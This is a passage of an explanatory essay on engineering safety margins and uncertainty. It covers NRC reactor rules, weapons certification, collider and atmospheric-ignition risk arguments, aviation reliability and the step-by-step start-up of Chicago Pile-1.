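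NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the wider package of changes removes "unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, broadly support the package but warn in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new weaknesses. The committee also describes draft guidance on rare events in general, under which analysts would use realistic methods but still evaluate the key uncertainties.

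Owners would probably use some of the margin they gained. The NRC expects that some could run their reactors at higher power. This could increase the overall risk, but the NRC would allow it if the increase in risk were small enough. Other changes could improve safety, such as adapting the emergency systems to smaller breaks, which are more likely. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October 2026, when the NRC completed its rule on reactors tested by other departments. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the president's order.

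### Margin divided by uncertainty

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, but its laboratories still have to certify every year that the weapons would work. In the early 2000s they developed a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. A weapon works in stages, and each stage has to deliver enough energy to start the next. For each critical step, the laboratories calculate a margin M, the amount by which the predicted performance exceeds the minimum the weapon needs. They also estimate U, the combined uncertainty in the prediction and the minimum. When M/U is well above 1, the step should succeed even if the estimates are off by as much as the laboratories think possible.

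In the imaginary reactor, M is the 350 °F between the central estimate and the limit. Ignorance about cooling contributes 150 °F to U and chance variation contributes 164 °F, for a total of 314 °F, so M/U is 1.1 and the reactor just passes. Adding the 100 °F for model error raises U to 414 °F and lowers M/U to 0.84.

An analyst who believed the three uncertainties were independent might combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. U would then be 244 °F and M/U would be 1.4, so the reactor would pass where it failed before, although neither the reactor nor the evidence has changed. Independent errors tend to cancel in part, so the lower U can be justified, but the analyst has to show that the errors are independent.

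The same ratio can also correspond to different probabilities of failure, depending on how U is defined. Suppose M/U is 2 and the errors follow a normal distribution. If U is one standard deviation, the chance of failure is about 1 in 44. If U is the error that engineers expect to be exceeded only 5% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. Both figures depend on the extreme tail of the distribution, where there is hardly ever any data.

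The US National Research Council reviewed the method in *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology for Assessing and Certifying the Reliability of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2009). Its committee considered the method sound and valuable, but found serious problems in estimating U. The codes modelled some physical processes crudely, and the laboratories lacked the computing power to guarantee that the numerical solutions had converged. The committee also thought the laboratories had paid too little attention to experiments that would validate the codes, and it raised the possibility of effects that nobody had thought of. These problems make U less certain, and an M/U of 3 gives little assurance if the true U could be four times the estimate.

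The weapons method accounts for uncertainty in the threshold as well as in the prediction, and doing the same would improve many other safety analyses. In the reactor rule, by contrast, the 2,200 °F threshold is an exact number.

### What a large margin can cover

A crude model with a large margin can support a stronger safety case than an excellent model with a small one. Suppose the temperature limit is 2,200 °F. If a crude model predicts a peak of 900 °F and could be wrong by 500 °F, M/U is 2.6. If a better model predicts 2,180 °F and could be wrong by only 30 °F, M/U is 0.67. Designers who cannot improve a model can often increase the margin instead by lowering the power or adding more water. The spare travel in the Space Shuttle's body flap provided the same kind of margin on the Shuttle's first flight.

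A safety margin works only if the engineers have good reason to believe that the prediction's error has an upper limit. Sometimes basic physics provides one. For example, the fuel in a small reactor might start at 600 °F after a pipe breaks and warm by 1 °F a second if nothing cooled it. If emergency water is certain to arrive within ten minutes, the fuel cannot get hotter than 1,200 °F. The engineers don't need to model how steam cools the cladding, because they have assumed that it doesn't, but they still have to be sure how much decay heat the fuel produces and that the water will arrive in time.

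The engineers who applied Crater to Columbia's foam had no such limit, so they could not have set a safe allowance by multiplying the equation's past errors.

A margin can also disappear suddenly. The reaction between zirconium and steam gives off heat and speeds up as the metal gets hotter. Near the temperature where this heat becomes important, a small error in the predicted cooling can produce a large error in the predicted peak temperature. Engineers therefore need to check how steeply the result changes near the limit. The NRC's draft guidance on rare events requires analysts to address such "cliff-edge effects".

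A large margin on one quantity may not protect against a failure that depends on another. Engineers use the 2,200 °F limit as a stand-in for their actual goal, a core that water can still cool. According to the NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), the temperature and oxidation limits help keep brittle cladding from breaking up and the fuel rods from collapsing into rubble. But they do not prevent hot cladding from ballooning and bursting while it is still soft, which can let fuel fragments escape.

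Ralph Meyer had petitioned the NRC to replace both limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that burst, 1% for a small pipe break and 10% for a large one. The NRC refused because it found too little evidence for those caps and judged the present limits adequate for the fuel it allows today. It also acknowledged that current analyses leave out the escape of fuel from burst rods, and that 1 to 3% of the fuel in the core might escape in a large break. Fuel that stays in the reactor longer is more likely to crumble, so such fuel could escape even when the temperature margin is comfortable.

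The limit itself may be out of date. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* proposed new criteria after researchers discovered more ways that cladding becomes brittle. The commissioners sent the draft final rule back to their staff in 2024. Meanwhile, the staff check every year that existing plants remain safe.

Varying a model's inputs cannot account for a process that the model leaves out or a mistake in its code. The reactor rule provides for such errors being found after a plant is licensed. An owner who finds one that affects the calculated temperature must estimate its effect and report it at least once a year. If the errors and changes to the model add up to more than 50 °F, the owner must report within 30 days. The sum ignores direction, so an error of 30 °F upward and another of 30 °F downward count as 60 °F, even though the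 predicted temperature has not changed.

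## Allowing for the chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose a team of engineers calculates that a new machine has one chance in a billion of causing a catastrophe. They have allowed for every uncertainty they know about, but not for the chance that the calculation is wrong. Even very careful people get more than one calculation in a billion wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include that chance. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

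P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The engineers' figure of one in a billion is P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. A decision-maker needs P(X), the chance of catastrophe all things considered. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

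P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the engineers' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total, while refining the analysis until it gives one in a trillion would hardly change it.

The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. In the reactor example, the chance of exceeding the temperature limit was 2.3% if steam cooled the fuel poorly, and adding one in a million to that makes no practical difference. It also applies when experts say that something is impossible. They mean that P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) can still be above zero if they might be wrong.

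### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers need a theory of gravity. They also need a model, which includes the asteroid's position and speed and a decision about which other planets to take into account. Finally, they have to do the calculation correctly. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then

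P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

This assumes that arithmetic errors are independent of whether the theory and model are adequate. If the three probabilities were 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the argument would have a 1.6% chance of being flawed.

Verification looks for errors in the calculation, and validation for errors in the model. Engineers usually take the theory for granted, and usually rightly, but the theory can also be wrong. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat through rock that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, so Kelvin could not have found the error by checking his work. Ord and colleagues used Castle Bravo as their example of a failed model, relying on the lithium explanation that Bates and Chadwick have since rejected.

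Ord and colleagues collected what evidence they could find on how often arguments fail:

- Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- In hospitals, staff got the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of the drugs they gave, although lives depended on it.
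- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.
- A search routine in the standard Java software libraries contained a bug for nine years before anyone noticed. It appeared only with very long lists.

Judging from the hospital figures, a reasonable guess is that people who assess risks make one error per thousand simple calculations. However, none of this evidence comes from safety analyses of reactors or particle colliders, and many of the errors would not change a paper's conclusion. The evidence makes a flaw rate of one in a billion not believable, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular analysis has a flaw rate of one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

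### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 a small group of American physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might make the nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who was there, recalled the discussion in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe soon calculated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely, and others at Los Alamos then studied the problem in more detail. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in report LA-602 in August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first atomic bomb test.

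Their argument compares the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose:

1. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they may fuse and release energy. Nobody had measured how often this happens. The physicists assumed that it happens about as often as the size of the nuclei allows, and that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, about the most they thought it could.
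2. The hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them. As the electrons swerve past nuclei, they give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it.
3. For each temperature, the physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain. They called the result the safety factor. If it stays above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out.

The safety factor was above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the temperature rose, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. The report's summary described this as "the only disquieting feature", as quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*.

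The physicists had deliberately exaggerated the gains, so the real margin was wider than a factor of 1.6, which looks small for a calculation on which the world depends. Nor could any bomb come close to heating enough air to the dangerous temperature. The fast particles from each reaction travel about 57 metres, so a ball of hot air with a smaller radius would lose much of its energy through its surface. To heat a ball of that radius to the dangerous temperature, a bomb would have to fission more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium and put all the energy into the air. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In a large ball of hot air, the escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off more of their energy.

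Bethe (1946) made a separate case in an article for the public. A bomb of that time heated the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centres of stars reach about 20 million. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, and even at their temperatures the main reactions take millions of years or more. Bethe argued that extrapolating from laboratory experiments was not risky, because the nuclei would be moving more slowly than in ordinary experiments and physicists had a well-tested theory for predicting what happens at lower energies. He treated the stars only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for their internal temperatures also came from theory.

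Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not claim complete certainty. They mentioned a distant possibility that air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) considers their argument convincing but sees no way to calculate a probability from it.

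The writer Pearl Buck nevertheless reported a probability after interviewing Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, in 1959. She reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. The figure later inspired the name of the "Compton constant", a proposed measure of the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

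Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent doubts this, because Compton apparently never corrected a story that made him look reckless, although he died only three years after it appeared. When Kent asked Bethe about the three-in-a-million figure in 2000, Bethe suggested through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Compton may well have believed the figure, since Bethe also said that Compton had not seen the calculations. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would mean about 7,000 expected deaths.

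Bethe held that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", which is a claim about P(X|A). He was right about the physics, but before Trinity a decision-maker also had to consider whether the physicists had missed something. The best reason to think they hadn't was that the energy balance, the size of the bomb and the behaviour of stars all supported the same conclusion, so it did not depend on a single calculation.

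### Colliders and cosmic rays

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started up in 2008, critics feared that a collision might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Physicists could not rely on established theory alone to rule out these disasters, because they had built the collider partly to find out where that theory fails.

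*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a study commissioned by CERN, compared the collider's proton collisions with those caused by cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth since it formed. Each of the collider's two largest detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its lifetime. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least as much collision energy, which is equivalent to about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so cosmic rays have carried out the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes there.

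This evidence guards against errors in theory because nobody needs to know what the collisions produce. If some undiscovered law of physics made the collisions deadly, it would have applied to cosmic rays too. The argument still depends on a model to show that the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters.

They differ in one important way. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, whatever they create keeps moving at enormous speed and might pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two protons meet head-on, so anything they create may move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined this problem for black holes in 2008. Their argument, which Ellis and colleagues adopted, has several layers:

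1. Black holes this small should decay almost at once. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes give off radiation, and quantum mechanics separately implies that anything particles can create by colliding can decay back into particles.
2. If they somehow don't decay, they should keep an electric charge, because the process that would neutralise them relies on much the same physics as Hawking's radiation. Matter slows charged objects down, so the Earth and the Sun would have trapped huge numbers of charged black holes made by cosmic rays. Both are still here.
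3. If black holes are both stable and neutral, fast ones could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Any kind that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago. Any other kind would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first.

The second layer is useful because it gets stronger if part of the first one fails. If Hawking was wrong about the radiation, black holes are more likely to stay charged, and the survival of the Earth and Sun then counts as evidence against the danger.

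*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, points out that CERN's 2003 safety study relied on black holes decaying, and that the emphasis had moved to cosmic rays by 2008 because critics had weakened the earlier argument. This change is less worrying than it sounds, since Ellis and colleagues kept the argument from decay and added evidence that would hold if it failed. The third layer eventually depended on eight specific white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano admitted that they could not guarantee that the Earth would trap black holes made by cosmic rays in every scenario, so Ellis and colleagues worded their conclusion too strongly when they wrote that there was "no conceivable danger".

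### Flaws in an earlier safety case

Physicists had already made mistakes in assessing an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. In 1999 Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the collider's chance of destroying the Earth with a strangelet was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the two-in-a-billion limit.

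Kent found a simpler mistake in how Dar and colleagues described their result. They wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but their upper limit on the risk was two in a billion per year, which adds up to 1 over that period. Their result was therefore compatible with a high chance of destroying the Earth. Busza and colleagues originally described a limit of one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew such statements after Kent criticised them. Both groups had calculated upper limits, so the true risk could have been zero. But the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of Busza and colleagues' original paper, and Kent knew of no attempt to seek approval again after it was revised.

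In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another gap. If collisions often destroyed planets, the only people left to consider the question would be on planets that had been lucky, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom got around this by using the date of the Earth's formation. If planets were frequently destroyed, most surviving observers would live on ones that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. By then the collider had been running for five years, and the argument for its safety had been incomplete. The argument from white dwarfs avoids this problem, at least for black holes, because people would still be here to notice if distant stars were disappearing.

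*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an even smaller number from the LHC debate, a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that Mangano mentioned at an Oxford conference. No human argument could be reliable enough to justify using that figure as the actual risk.

### Objections to the correction

The most obvious objection is that the new probabilities are guesses. In the opening example, the answer depends almost entirely on them:

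| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Ord and colleagues agree that the chance of catastrophe if a safety argument is flawed is especially hard to estimate. For the LHC, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, running the collider would be acceptable only if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw was below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the existing report.

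A physicist could reasonably reply that 0.15% is not very low. A mistake in the safety report would not make the danger real. Black holes would also have to form, remain stable, lose their charge and grow quickly, and no known theory predicts all of this. The objection therefore weakens the authors' conclusion about the LHC more than their formula. Leaving out the guesses would mean assuming that the chance of a flaw is zero, which is a worse guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Somebody had to decide whether to launch, even though the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

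When an analysis estimates a risk at one in a billion, nearly any doubt about the analysis raises the overall estimate, because the true risk could be lower by at most one in a billion but higher by far more. With a moderate estimate, extra uncertainty could lower the overall estimate as easily as raise it.

Another objection is that this reasoning could forbid almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out.

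This works for pencils but is less convincing for research, where somebody can usually imagine a way for a new experiment to go wrong. Kent calculates that the standards used for radiation hazards would require a risk of global catastrophe below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If an argument for safety has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the yearly risk given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion, which seems hard to show without evidence from nature. A society that applied this standard to every imagined danger would do very little new physics, so people have to judge which dangers have a plausible enough mechanism to deserve the analysis.

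The most useful way to reduce the risk from a flawed analysis is to support its conclusion with independent arguments. If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team try to show that the danger is real while another assesses it neutrally. Arguments are rarely fully independent, though, because two groups may use the same data or share an assumption that neither has questioned.

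### How people know that airliners are reliable

Engineers multiply probabilities in the same way when they install backup equipment. If each of two computers has one chance in 10,000 of failing during a flight, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only one flight in 100 million. Engineers can test each computer enough to support the one-in-10,000 figure, so they can claim a reliability for the pair that no test could demonstrate directly.

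In *Rational Accidents* (2023), Downer, a British researcher on technology and society, argues that tests and models of this kind cannot justify engineers' claims that their most dangerous machines are extremely reliable. A model can miss that two computers share a design fault, or that a fire in one may spread to the other. Tests have a similar weakness. Aircraft engine makers, for example, fire dead birds into running engines and have to judge whether the number, size and speed of the birds match what an engine will meet in the air. The differences that might matter are endless, and no test can show that the engineers have thought of them all. An analysis can therefore contain an error that nobody could reasonably have detected.

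Yet airliners are about as reliable as their makers predict. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, attributes this to practices outside the formal calculations. Manufacturers build large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, which fly for many millions of hours. Investigators study the failures, and engineers apply the findings to the next design, which they keep as close to the last one as they can. The forecast for a new airliner therefore rests mostly on the expectation that it will behave like the previous ones.

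Critics of this view note that engineering obviously works. Downer quotes one historian who observes that "most of our stuff works most of the time", and replies that this is a much lower standard than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A small misjudgment about a test can invalidate a claim that something will almost never fail, even if it would hardly matter for a phone that only has to work most of the time. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about software by working out how little a test record without failures proves.

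Downer argues that aviation's success does not carry over to reactors, although regulators assess both in similar ways. There are too few reactors, with too many designs, for their operating record to confirm the calculated accident rates. Even within aviation, Concorde had little in common with other airliners, and only 14 entered airline service. One crashed in 2000, and that accident alone gave Concorde a much worse fatal crash rate than ordinary jets.

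The argument is strongest against very small calculated probabilities. It is weaker against a large margin that rests on basic physics, or a containment building that limits the harm if the analysis is wrong. Designers of a new system can also reuse as much of older designs as possible, so that at least some of its parts have a service record.

The rest of the evidence has to come from the new system itself, ideally while little is at stake. Ellis and colleagues planned to collect such evidence at the LHC. Their case against strangelets relied on a model in which collisions between heavy nuclei are far too hot for strangelets to form. They calculated that the first thousand such collisions would be enough to begin testing the model, and made that test one of the first tasks in analysing the data.

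## Starting the new system in predicted steps

On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi and his team started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1. They had tested its materials in smaller assemblies and measured its response as they built it, and on the day of the startup they predicted the result of each step. The design estimate of how big the pile had to be was quite wrong, which the team learned from measurements they took while it was still too small to run. Some writers on AI safety now cite the startup as a model of how to start something dangerous.

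A pile, as physicists then called a reactor, was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three new neutrons fly out. Some split more nuclei, some are absorbed by the graphite or its impurities, and some escape through the surface. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, sustains itself if k is exactly 1, in which case the pile is critical, and grows if k is above 1.

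### Testing the materials first

A large pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface than a small one, so k rises with size. The team first needed to know k for an infinitely large pile, which would lose none. If that value was below 1, no pile made of those materials could sustain a chain reaction.

The physicists measured it with exponential piles, which were far too small to go critical. They put a source of neutrons near the bottom and counted neutrons at several heights. The count falls exponentially with height, and it falls more slowly if the uranium replaces more of the lost neutrons. Let b be the height over which the count falls by a factor of 2.718, a the effective width of the pile, and L a measure of how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. Then

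k = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the readings for pile number 18, which contained uranium oxide and was about 257 cm wide. Between two heights 126 cm apart, the count fell from about 34,000 to about 4,600, which makes b about 62.7 cm. L² was 712 square centimetres, so k was 1.03. Purer graphite raised k to 1.04, and uranium metal in the best graphite raised it to 1.07. The team had only about six tons of metal and put it at the centre, where it would be most effective.

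According to *Piles of piles* (2020), a history of these experiments, physicists built 29 exponential piles in all. Chicago Pile-1 combined the three kinds of material, so its designers had to average the three values of k and work out how many neutrons would escape from a pile of finite size. They planned a rough sphere about 75 layers of brick high. They worried mainly that it would not go critical, so they made it generously large. They also surrounded it with a square balloon so that they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, but they never needed to.

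### Finding the critical layer before reaching it

Uranium gives off a few neutrons without any help. In a pile with k below 1, each of these starts a chain that eventually dies out, and the average number of neutrons in the chain is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

Each source neutron leads to a total of 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The neutron count therefore climbs steeply as the pile approaches criticality, and one divided by the count falls towards zero. A team can track this falling value to estimate where the pile will go critical while it is still safely below that point.

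Each night the Chicago team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and each morning they measured its radioactivity, A. Even if k for the infinite material were exactly 1, A would rise as the pile grew, because a bigger pile contains more uranium and keeps more of its neutrons. A would then be proportional to the square of the pile's effective radius, R. The team therefore plotted R²/A, which stays constant if k is exactly 1 and falls to zero as a pile approaches criticality.

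Here are four of the readings:

| Layers built | R (cm) | A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 128 | 42 | 390 |
| 19 | 158 | 78 | 320 |
| 25 | 200 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 265 | 470 | 149 |

The best straight line through these points drops by about 11 per layer and reaches zero at layer 49. Fermi's full curve reached zero at about layer 56.

The line is off by seven layers mainly because the layers were not equal steps. The top of the pile was a dome, so the later layers were smaller. Each layer added about 7 cm to the effective radius between layers 15 and 25, but only about 4 cm between layers 47 and 57. If the same four values of R²/A are plotted against the radius, the line reaches zero at about 353 cm, which the pile reached at about layer 56. The match is this close partly by luck, since the last two readings alone give 345 cm, or layer 54. But most of the error came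 from extrapolating along the wrong variable, layer number instead of radius, as it did when engineers judged the Space Shuttle's wind-tunnel data by speed and overlooked temperature.

The team could also repeat the extrapolation after each new reading. A line through the readings at layers 36 and 41 points to layer 51, a line through those at 47 and 51 points to layer 55, and a line through those at 51 and 54 points to layer 56. By the end, the team was extrapolating only two layers ahead, so even a poor choice of variable had little effect on the prediction.

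The early estimates erred on the safe side, because a team that expects criticality at layer 49 takes precautions sooner than it needs to. But a straight line drawn early will put the critical point too late if the curve stays high and then bends sharply downward. Besides extrapolating, Fermi's team slid strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons strongly, into slots in the pile well before the critical layer. Once a day they took the strips out, with precautions, to check how close the pile was to criticality.

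Reactor operators still approach criticality in much this way. *Simulation of the CP-1 model* (2023), from France's atomic energy commission (CEA), simulated the pile with a modern computer code and reproduced the measured curve fairly well. The physicists already knew the measurements, so this was a weaker test than a blind prediction.

### When a generous estimate is the dangerous one

The team stopped building at layer 57. According to the U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile had reached only three quarters of the height needed under the most cautious estimates, which showed that the values of k from the exponential piles were too low.

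The error in k was small, 0.003 or 0.004 by Fermi's estimate. By his figures, the exponential piles implied a critical radius of about 367 cm, and the actual radius was about 355 cm. That difference accounts for only about three of the 18 layers the team didn't need. Most of the rest were presumably a deliberate margin in the design.

The estimates were cautious for a team afraid that the pile would not start. For a team afraid that it would run away, they erred in the dangerous direction, because the pile could go critical while the plan still called for many more layers. Fermi's figures give a rough idea of what a completed sphere would have done. The finished pile was 388 cm from centre to edge at its widest, and L² was about 700. A sphere with that radius and no cadmium in it would have had

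k − 1 ≈ π² × 700 × (1/355² − 1/388²) ≈ 0.009

The pile as built had a k of 1.0006 with all the cadmium out. A pile with a k of 1.009 would have behaved very differently, because some of the neutrons from fission are released after a delay.

### Delayed neutrons

Nearly all the neutrons from a fission appear at once. In a graphite pile, each of these prompt neutrons takes roughly a thousandth of a second to slow down and cause another fission. At k = 1.0006, the number of generations the reaction needs to double is

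ln 2 / 0.0006 ≈ 1,155

With only prompt neutrons, the power would therefore double about every 1.2 seconds. Anyone moving a rod by hand would struggle to keep up.

A small fraction of the neutrons come from fragments of the split nucleus, which release them seconds or even minutes later. *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a training text for reactor operators, uses a fraction of 0.0065 and an average delay of 12.5 seconds in its example. With those figures, the average time between generations is

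0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.082 seconds

and 1,155 generations take about 95 seconds. Fermi measured a doubling about once a minute. The simple average overstates the time somewhat, because the slowest neutrons lag behind a growing reaction and contribute less to it. It is still much closer than the 1.2 seconds that would apply without delayed neutrons.

The Chicago physicists knew about this effect before they built the pile. In a May 1942 report, which the U.S. Government account quotes, Snell, Nedzel and Ibser described bombarding 106 pounds of uranium oxide with neutrons, switching off the beam, and filming the dials of a counter as the remaining neutrons died away. They found four groups of delayed neutrons, with half-lives from 2.5 to 57 seconds, and estimated that about 1% of all fission neutrons were delayed. Their estimate was higher than the modern figure, but it was enough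 to show that people could control a pile if they kept k close to 1.

Delayed neutrons slow the reaction's growth only until k − 1 exceeds the delayed fraction, which is 0.0065 in this example. Beyond that threshold, prompt neutrons can sustain the growth by themselves. In Chicago Pile-1, k − 1 stayed below a tenth of the threshold. A pile at k = 1.009 would be past it, and its power would double several times a second.

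This is why the size of each step matters. In the typical pile described in the same government account, no single control rod changes k by more than 0.002. If such a pile is just critical, an operator who pulls one rod all the way out by mistake still has time to put it back.

### The day of the start-up

The pile had no radiation shielding and no cooling system, so the rods were the main protection. Any one of the cadmium strips was enough to keep the pile below critical. Weights would pull two safety rods in within about two seconds. An automatic control rod could also move in if the neutron intensity rose too high, though it took 20 seconds. The physicist George Weil moved the last rod by hand from the floor of the court.

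The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes two manual safeguards. Norman Hilberry stood on the balcony with an axe, ready to cut the rope that held back an emergency rod called Zip. Three men on a platform above the pile were ready to flood it with a cadmium solution if the rods failed.

At 10:37 Fermi told Weil to pull the rod out until 13 feet of it remained inside. A pen was tracing the neutron intensity on a chart. Fermi pointed to a spot on the paper and said the trace would rise to that point and level off. A few minutes later it did. Weil pulled the rod out another foot, then six inches, and so on through the morning, and each time Fermi correctly predicted where the trace would level off.

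As long as the pile was below critical, the neutron intensity should have leveled off at a definite value for each rod position. If it had leveled off higher than Fermi forecast, the pile would have been closer to critical than the team believed, and the next pull of the rod might have been too long. The team would have learned this while the intensity was still too low to hurt anyone.

The procedure included waiting between rod movements, because the intensity takes a long time to settle just below critical. Anyone who moved the rod again too soon would have had no settled value to compare with the forecast.

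At about 11:35 the automatic rod slammed in because somebody had set its trip point too low. Nothing was wrong with the pile. Fermi sent everyone to lunch, and the team reset the rod before continuing in the afternoon.

The instruments also caused some trouble. Crawford Greenewalt of the chemical company DuPont recorded in an eyewitness note, published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, that the neutron count was near or above the highest rate anyone could count accurately. The observers therefore relied on a recorder with two ranges, one about twenty times as sensitive as the other. When the pen ran off the paper at 2:50, they had to change the scale.

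At 3:25 Fermi asked for the control rod to be pulled out another foot and predicted that this time the trace would not level off. It kept climbing. He calculated the rate of rise on a slide rule, waited, calculated it again, and announced that the reaction was self-sustaining. The reaction ran for 28 minutes and reached about half a watt.

Accounts differ on what ended the run. According to the Department of Energy's history, Fermi ordered Zip inserted at 3:53. According to Fermi's own report, the automatic safety device operated at about half a watt. Ten days later the team ran the pile at about 200 watts. The chain reaction was easy to control by then, but the team went no higher because the pile lacked shielding and more power would have sent too much radiation outside the building.

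The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* quotes official historians who called the experiment a "gamble" in one of the most densely populated areas of the country. That is a fair criticism of the site. Fermi had persuaded Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, that a runaway reaction was not a realistic danger, and the evidence from the foil readings and delayed neutrons was strong. Predicting each step made an accident much less likely, but if Fermi had overlooked something, there was no containment building or empty land around the pile to limit the harm.

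### Reactor tests and hold points today

Operators of pressurised-water reactors, the commonest type of power reactor, repeat a version of this procedure after every refuelling. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-19.6.1, sets out the tests. Before start-up, analysts calculate how the new core should behave. The operators then bring the reactor to criticality at almost no power, measure it, and compare. Typical limits on the difference are:

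| Quantity | Allowed difference from prediction |
|---|---|
| Boron in the cooling water when the reactor goes critical | 50 parts per million |
| Strength of each group of control rods | 15% |
| Combined strength of the groups measured | 10% |
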